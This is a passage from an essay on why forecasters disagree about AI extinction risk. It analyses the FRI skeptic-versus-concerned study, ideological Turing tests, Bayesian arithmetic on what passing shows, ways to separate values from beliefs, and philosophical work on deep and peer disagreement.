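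The two groups also disagreed about how hard it is to kill everyone. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1%, several times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's median was 32%. The skeptics' belief that some people would survive explains part of the disagreement, but the groups still differed widely on this question, which allowed for survivors.

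### Where each side starts

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement came from differences that go beyond AI. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned forecasters reasoned from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived.

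A concerned participant called Teshi described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Each group then multiplies the probabilities on its list. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. Two people could agree on every number and still get opposite answers because they had chosen different lists.

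The two groups also had different epistemic standards. The concerned gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Blake, a skeptic, thought that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", and another skeptic said that thought experiments at college had taught him to distrust them. The concerned replied that past cases are a poor guide to something so new. Both sides accepted that the other's way of reasoning sometimes works. Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't say why people preferred one or the other, but suggested training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

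### Judging the summaries as an ITT

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. They call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. Judged as an ideological Turing test, the study provides only moderate evidence for this claim.

After the project, FRI asked participants for each side's three best arguments. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and compared each group's account of its own arguments with the other group's account of them. Many themes appeared in both accounts. Skeptics knew that the concerned group worries about rapid progress, instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure. The concerned group knew that skeptics distrust theoretical arguments, think that killing everyone is hard, and expect people to notice dangers in time.

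But the researchers made the comparison themselves, knowing who had written what. They didn't show the summaries to judges from the other side or compare an imitator's score with a baseline, so nobody passed or failed in the sense used in the experiments described earlier. Agreement at the level of headings is also easy to achieve. Someone could write "Alignment is hard" after spending 80 hours on the subject or after reading a newspaper article about it.

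Some of the summaries would probably have revealed which side their writers were on. Skeptics were much more likely than the concerned to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern. Claire, for example, wrote that since nobody knows what advanced AI could do, we should plan for the absolute worst. This is an argument for taking an unlikely disaster seriously, and most of the concerned participants didn't consider the disaster unlikely. Liron Shapira had failed Robin Hanson for much the same mistake. Still, Claire may have understood the other side well. FRI mixed up an ITT with a steelman by asking for the *best* arguments, and a skeptic who thinks the risk is tiny may find precaution the best reason for concern.

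Another skeptic, Flint, wrote that AI would almost certainly reach "super-sentience" before 2100 and leave humanity at its mercy. None of the concerned side's arguments that Rosenberg and colleagues quote in this comparison mentions sentience, so a judge would notice the word at once, though Flint may have meant only very high intelligence. Blake, by contrast, wrote in character: "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument" against worrying about instrumental convergence. A concerned judge might well have accepted that as the work of a concerned forecaster.

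The concerned side's summaries also largely missed one of the skeptics' main arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. The researchers' list of what the concerned said on the skeptics' behalf has no heading for this argument, although a few of the concerned mentioned slow economic growth or delays in putting AI to use. The omission seems important, since the thousand-year survey suggests that timing is one of the largest differences between the groups.

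FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group in general, but not whether they felt that it had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned were satisfied or very satisfied, while one skeptic and three of the concerned were dissatisfied or worse. Some added that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or the facts. These ratings don't show whether participants felt understood, because people can be satisfied with a polite opponent who has misunderstood them. The video calls gave people a chance to correct a summary of their views, as Rapoport's rule requires, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how often anyone did.

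FRI came close to having a proper test, because each participant had given arguments for both sides, much as Brand and colleagues' participants did for veganism and Brexit. FRI could have removed the names, mixed the real arguments with the imitations and asked concerned and skeptical people from outside the study to judge them. With only 11 writers on each side, the test would have detected only large differences, but it would have been better evidence than the researchers' own reading.

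### Scientists who have worked with their opponents

The 22 participants barely changed their views over eight weeks, which is not so unusual for an adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. (Philip Tetlock also worked on the FRI study.) When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said there had been some change, 24% said there had been none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held in different conditions.

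The FRI participants look more flexible than this if we count only how many changed their forecasts. Excluding one who had made a typing error, 15 of the 22 ended with a different forecast, and 11 of those 15 had moved towards the other side. But their changes were mostly small, and several had nothing to do with the discussions. The scholars were describing changes from memory, and nobody had recorded their beliefs beforehand. None of them said that the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that the opponent hadn't changed enough. Organisers who rely on such reports will probably be told that the other side should have moved further.

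The scholars' figures may also be too favourable. All respondents came from projects that had been published or were close to it, so the survey doesn't cover collaborations that broke down. Still, most thought the work was better than their other research, none thought it was worse, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those only in the right circumstances. They advised choosing opponents carefully, appointing a neutral arbiter, and writing down everyone's predictions and conditional beliefs at the start, all of which FRI did.

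The scholars had a large advantage over FRI's forecasters because they could run an experiment and look at the result together. The forecasters had to guess how they would react to events that might not happen until 2030. Yet Isch and colleagues found that even with new data, people rarely gave up their original theory, though one scholar said they do become slightly more open-minded.

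## What can be inferred when both sides understand and still disagree

Suppose an organiser runs a blind ITT on AI risk, with a proper baseline, and both the concerned and the skeptical participants pass but still disagree as much as before. Their passing makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the disagreement and every other explanation more likely. A difference in values is only one of those other explanations, so the result doesn't establish that the two sides want different things.

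### How much a pass rules out

Before the test, the organiser might think there is a 40% chance that the disagreement comes mainly from misunderstanding, 30% from different priors or epistemic standards, 15% from evidence that only one side has, and 15% from different values. These figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the test is easy, so that two sides who misunderstand each other still have a 0.5 chance of both passing because they know each other's slogans. Two sides who understand each other have a 0.8 chance. If both pass, the organiser uses Bayes' rule, multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of a pass under that explanation, then dividing by the total. Misunderstanding gives 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the other three explanations together give 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the probability of misunderstanding falls to 0.20/0.68,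 or about 29%. If a stricter test lowers the 0.5 chance to 0.1, the probability of misunderstanding falls to about 8%.

| Main source of the disagreement | Before the test | Both pass an easy test | Both pass a strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 40% | 29% | 8% |
| Priors or standards | 30% | 35% | 46% |
| Unshared evidence | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Values | 15% | 18% | 23% |

After both sides pass the easy test, misunderstanding is still a more likely explanation for their disagreement than a difference in values. After either test, a difference in priors or standards is twice as likely as a difference in values, just as it was at the start. Passing can't change that ratio, because people who differ in values are as likely to pass as people who differ in priors or standards. Even a perfect test, which nobody who misunderstood could pass, would raise the probability of a difference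 in values only to 25%. If the two sides then shared all their evidence and still disagreed, that probability would rise to 33%, so an organiser who concluded that they differed in values would be wrong two times in three.

The ratio would change if one kind of difference made passing harder. Unfamiliar standards might, because the imitator would have to reason in an unfamiliar way to answer a judge's new questions. If that lowered the chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.6, the strict test would leave priors or standards at 39% and values at 26%. But people may find it hard to speak for values that repel them, which would shift the ratio in the opposite direction.

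An organiser who thought before the test that different values were four times as likely as different standards to explain the disagreement would still think so afterwards. Any conclusion about values therefore comes from what the organiser already believed, and the organiser would need to ask other questions to check it.

### Questions that separate values from beliefs

Take a costly precaution, such as a long pause in AI development, and assume for now that it would remove the risk completely. Someone who weighs only expected loss multiplies the probability of catastrophe, p, by how bad it would be, and supports the precaution if the result is greater than the cost:

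p × loss > cost, or p > cost/loss

If the precaution counts as a loss of 2 and a catastrophe as a loss of 100, in the same units, the threshold is 2%. The table uses invented values for these losses and applies the calculation to the median forecasts at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, which were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptical group.

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss | Threshold | Supports a precaution that costs 2? |
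|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 2% | Yes |
| 0.12% | 100 | 2% | No |
| 0.12% | 10,000 | 0.02% | Yes |
| 20% | 5 | 40% | No |

A person's position on a precaution such as a pause doesn't show what they value. Two people who both count the loss as 100 can disagree about the precaution because their forecasts differ. If the more skeptical one instead counts the loss as 10,000, perhaps because they include all the people who would never be born, the two agree about the precaution even though their forecasts remain far apart. Two people who both put the risk at 20% can also disagree if one counts the loss as only 5, perhaps because they would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors.

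After an ITT, an organiser can therefore ask participants which policy they would support at a given probability: "Suppose you became convinced that the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, and that a ten-year pause would halve it. Would you support the pause?" Repeating the question at 0.1%, 1% and 20% shows roughly where each person switches from opposing the pause to supporting it. If concerned and skeptical participants switch at about the same point, different values probably don't explain their disagreement over the pause. Ann and Ben both switched at 10%, so their disagreement about a pause came entirely from their forecasts.

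The organiser has to specify in the question how much of the risk the pause would remove. If it removed only half, the threshold in the first row would rise from 2% to 4%. If it removed only a twentieth, the threshold would be 40%, and someone at 20% would oppose the pause even if they valued human survival as much as the pause's supporters did. If the question leaves this out, the organiser could mistake doubts about whether governments can enforce a pause for indifference to extinction.

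The organiser should then fix the values and ask for the probability: "Suppose a committee has already decided how bad each outcome would be and what to do at each level of risk. What is the chance? We will judge your answer only on accuracy." If two people still say 20% and 0.12%, they disagree about the world. If someone's answer differs greatly from their earlier one, the earlier number probably partly reflected their feelings about what ought to happen.

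A third question helps to separate priors from standards. The organiser describes one new piece of evidence, such as independent testers finding a hidden goal in a leading AI system, and asks how far it would move each person. Someone who goes from 20% to 33% has doubled their odds, as has someone who goes from 0.12% to 0.24%. These two agree about how strong the evidence is but started from different probabilities. If the skeptic wouldn't move at all, they disagree about how strong the evidence is. The organiser should also ask each person which facts influenced them most and check whether the other person already knew those facts.

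Some people think it is wrong to impose any risk of extinction on others without their consent, and would support a pause at every probability on the list. This is also a difference in values, and the policy question would reveal it, but the threshold formula would not explain it.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of concerned and skeptical people these questions. The closest evidence is Koçak and colleagues' analysis of the Lex Fridman podcast. In its first version, from December 2025, they found no significant disagreement on moral values.

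That version covered 463 episodes, up to April 2025. Two language models separately rebuilt each guest's arguments as chains of premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. Of the 1,072 disagreeing pairs of arguments about existential risk, only 1.23% first split over a moral premise, compared with a base rate of about 15% for such premises. None of the 39 disagreeing pairs about jobs split over values.

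A later version of the study, with more episodes, newer models and revised instructions, raised the share of disagreements traced to values from 1.23% to the 11% quoted near the start. Two doctoral students who checked samples of the models' work also preferred the later version. In the earlier one, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they found arguments that the models had missed. In the later one, both fully accepted 196 of 200. So the share grew as the method improved, though it remained small.

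The design also makes differences in values hard to find. In the first version, guests left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in by assuming that each argument was coherent. A model will supply "extinction is bad" for nearly anyone. The scheme records only whether a speaker thinks something is good or bad, so it would not distinguish someone who counts extinction as a loss of 100 from someone who counts it as a loss of 10,000. Looking for the first split has a similar effect, because people arguing about risk usually say what will happen before they say how bad it would be. When two guests disagree about both, their first split will often be over the forecast.

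Koçak and colleagues found that when podcast guests argue about AI risk, they mostly argue about how the world works, but more research wouldn't necessarily settle the argument. The researchers sorted the causal disagreements about existential risk into 63 questions under 12 themes, and found the same tension throughout. Some guests see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while others expect complex systems to behave in ways their designers can't foresee. The researchers think experiments could address a few of the themes, such as the effects of regulation, but that evidence can do little to settle others, including whether the danger lies in advanced AI itself or only in how people use it.

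### Who moves after hearing the arguments

If people disagreed mainly because some had never heard the arguments, hearing the arguments should change newcomers' views a lot and well-informed people's views very little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a pattern like this. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

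About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after it. The main question, about extinction or disempowerment, came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with the added assumption that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the average of the range midpoints rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
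|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The 20% in the last row is two people, so it is not evidence that experts in general become less worried. The finding that people changed their views less the more they already knew is better supported, and it fits with the small shifts among Field's experts and the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics. Once people know the arguments, hearing them again has little effect, and their remaining disagreement is probably not due to a lack of exposure.

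But we can't tell from the study whether the newcomers raised their estimates for good reasons. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. A skeptical speaker might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates by as much. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard someone argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. The newcomers had also chosen to attend, and their median answer beforehand was already between 40% and 60%.

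Before the event, people who knew a great deal about the case for concern were no more worried than people who knew a little. This gives some reason to doubt that explaining the arguments will end the disagreement. If hearing the case permanently raised people's estimates of the risk, the well-informed should have started higher. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may also find the counterarguments. A second survey a few months later would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

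The audience also shows that people can agree on a priority without agreeing on a forecast. Before the talk, 43% put the risk below 40%, yet 93% of the whole audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so at least 36% held both views.

### When values influence the probabilities

The questions for separating values from beliefs work best if a person's forecast doesn't depend on their values, but there are reasons to doubt this. In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Michael Hannon draws on Dan Kahan's research on how culture affects beliefs about risk. Most people accept good evidence that antibiotics work, but they are much less open to evidence that threatens their core values or identity. On such subjects, they tend to fit their factual beliefs to the values of their group.

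This could happen with AI. An engineer who came to believe that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone might have to give up a well-paid job and admit that the work had been reckless, while a safety researcher who came to believe that the chance was 0.1% might have to admit to wasting ten years. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers' choice of career could bias their estimates downwards. In the first version of the podcast study, technology executives were less likely than academics to be pessimistic about AI, though the difference was only marginally significant. Guests from government and the media were more likely than academics to be pessimistic.

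Values can also affect a forecast even when the forecaster has no personal stake in it. Someone who thinks missing a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm may need less evidence before calling a risk serious. If a journalist asks them for a number, they may give the high end of the range they find plausible, while someone more worried about needless panic may give the low end.

The philosopher Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, distinguishes between the practical benefits of a belief and the evidence for it. A hostage may be more likely to survive if he believes his captors will release him. A reporter at the scene has the same evidence but no such reason to be optimistic. The hostage's optimism may be sensible in practice, but the evidence doesn't support it any better than it would support the reporter's. Likewise, an engineer's belief that AI is safe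 might make it easier to go to work each morning, but that isn't evidence that AI is safe.

But a motive that distorts someone's forecast is not the same as a difference in values. The engineer and the safety researcher may both think extinction is the worst thing that could happen, and they would gain nothing by negotiating over how bad it is. Each side can also accuse the other of motivated reasoning, and where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Feldman, an atheist, says he could defend his atheism by explaining religious belief as the product of a psychological need. He is inclined to accept some such explanation but admits that his conjectures are highly speculative. Explaining an opponent's forecast by their salary is usually just as speculative.

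The reply shows that the question is still factual, but facts may not settle it. If Kahan is right, people whose identity depends on an answer may resist evidence as stubbornly as if they were defending a moral principle. An organiser can look for this by asking half the participants about a pause before asking for their probability, and the other half afterwards. If thinking about the policy first changes the forecasts, values are probably affecting them. This test needs far more than 11 people on each side.

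### Disagreement after everything has been shared

Two sides can still disagree when they understand each other, have shared their evidence, and have no obvious motive to get the answer wrong. Two philosophers explain such a disagreement very differently, but neither explanation requires a difference in values.

Robert Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985) begins with an ordinary argument. A man says he is taking a certain road so he can pick up the fish last, and someone objects that the ice cream will melt. They can argue about this because they share much that neither mentions, including knowledge of the local roads and a preference for fresh fish and frozen ice cream. People who argue also need shared ways of settling disputes. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, because both trust the record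 book.

Fogelin argues that deep disagreements come from a clash between "framework propositions", the principles that people usually take for granted when they argue. They can arise even when both parties are unbiased, consistent and rigorous. His main examples are moral. Two people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating, and even that human life is sacred, but still disagree about abortion because they disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Stating the principle openly doesn't help much, because it belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such a disagreement, leaving only persuasion.

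Fogelin concentrates on deep disagreements produced by clashes of belief. Two people in such a disagreement could agree on every ordinary fact, want the same things, and still be unable to settle their argument. He adds in a note that differences in preference can also produce deep disagreements, and that clashes of belief and of preference are related.

Much of the AI risk debate is ordinary argument in Fogelin's sense. When AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept the result. But no record can settle how much weight a theoretical argument deserves compared with the history of technology, and Ann and Ben had this problem when each relied on standards the other had just questioned. An organiser can ask both sides what would settle a point. If they name the same procedure, their disagreement on that point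 isn't deep, however angry they are.

*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. Some philosophers take him to mean that people can't argue rationally about framework principles at all. Others think the difficulty is that the two parties lack common ground. The second reading leaves an organiser more to do, because opponents can sometimes create common ground, for example by agreeing in advance which evaluators to trust.

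Feldman is more demanding. His students, some religious and others atheist, liked to say that reasonable people can disagree. He argues that this isn't true of "epistemic peers", people who are about equally intelligent and well informed, once they have discussed a question fully and shared their evidence. He relies on what he calls the Uniqueness Thesis, the view that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude towards a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment.

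Feldman gives the example of a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them can be guilty. Since the evidence against each man is also evidence that the other is innocent, the only reasonable response is to suspend judgment. Feldman applies the same reasoning to two people who discover that they start from different principles. Each needs a reason to prefer their own, and if neither has one, both should suspend judgment.

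On this view, if two peers share all their evidence and still disagree about a fact, at least one has misjudged that evidence. The argument by elimination leaves out this explanation. Feldman thinks that in some cases, such as astrology, one side is plainly mistaken, but that in harder cases neither side can tell who made the mistake, and both should give up their confident beliefs.

This advice is difficult to apply to probabilities. Suppose two people with forecasts of 20% and 0.12% accept that they are peers and agree to meet in the middle. The ordinary average of their forecasts is about 10%. If they instead take the square root of the product of their odds, they get a probability of about 1.7%. Both methods are reasonable, but with a threshold of 2%, they would support the precaution under the first and reject it under the second. So even two people who have the same values and defer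 to each other equally still have to choose how to average their forecasts.

Others have challenged Feldman's view. Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, argues that Feldman treats starting points like ordinary evidence, but people who lack shared background assumptions can't assess them that way. Catherine Elgin objects in Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* that peers tend to disagree wherever a question is complicated, so following Feldman's advice leads us towards skepticism about vast areas of inquiry. In an interview with the University of Rochester, Feldman notes that some philosophers reject the Uniqueness Thesis and think the same evidence can justify more than one attitude. If they are right, the person at 20% and the person at 0.12% might both be reasonable.

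Suspending judgment wouldn't tell anyone what to do about AI. Feldman describes two people who come to a fork in the road and can't find out which branch is right. They may reasonably choose different branches, but neither may reasonably believe that their own choice is correct. Governments are in a similar position, because allowing AI development to continue is also a choice. They still need a probability, or a range of them, to compare with a threshold.

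### Whether understanding requires feeling the pull

All of this assumes that the two sides understand each other. Hannon's "empathetic understanding" requires more than knowing an opponent's reasons. It means re-enacting their thoughts, which involves temporarily setting aside one's own beliefs and imagining having theirs. To understand why someone voted for Donald Trump, for example, we have to see what made that choice look good to the voter.

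Hannon recommends the ITT, which he calls the political Turing test, as an imperfect but useful check on whether someone has this kind of understanding. He would accept a neutral judge, though the street-crossing study suggests that may be too lenient. He says this understanding doesn't require anyone to change their mind, and he thinks it is valuable even when it brings nobody closer to the truth, because people who despise each other can't work together.

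But Hannon makes a remark in a footnote that is hard to reconcile with this. Following the philosopher Olivia Bailey, he says it is difficult to keep empathising with someone's perspective without coming to see it as at least partly appropriate. If we empathise with a colleague's frustration, we tend to think they are right to be frustrated. For this reason, he worries about trying to empathise with terrorists.

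If he is right, skeptics and concerned people who fully understood each other's views would feel somewhat drawn to them. Someone who passed an ITT without feeling this would have learned only what to say. The experiment in which students argued for the opposite side gives this only mixed support, because their views shifted on average, but the most convincing students shifted no more than the rest. Ron Stallworth's case shows that someone can pass without feeling drawn to the other view, though it doesn't settle whether full understanding requires that feeling.

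A person can also find an argument compelling without believing its conclusion, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A skeptic may be frightened by the thought of a species more intelligent than our own, yet distrust that fear because other vivid predictions have turned out wrong.

Understanding should not require this feeling. If nobody could understand the case for concern without being moved by it, believers could dismiss every unmoved skeptic as someone who hadn't understood, and skeptics could dismiss believers in the same way. A careful critic may also understand a view such as astrology perfectly well and find nothing attractive in it. Hannon, again citing Bailey, warns that failing to imagine someone's point of view is not evidence of whether it is correct.

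An organiser can still ask participants which argument on the other side they find hardest to dismiss, and what their probability would be if they trusted it completely. A skeptic who names a particular argument and says 15% has probably thought the case through as someone who accepts it would. If a skeptic can't name one, they may have missed something, and the organiser could ask a concerned participant to suggest what it is.

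Someone who feels no pull from an argument also has to decide how much weight to give the fact that others do. Feldman imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of the same window. One seems to see the dean on the lawn, and the other sees nobody there. He thinks that once they have told each other what they see, neither can simply trust their own eyes, because "evidence of evidence is evidence". On this view, a skeptic who sees no force in the argument from instrumental convergence needs a reason to trust that reaction over the reactions of the careful people who find it compelling, and so does a concerned researcher who is unmoved by humanity's long record of survival.
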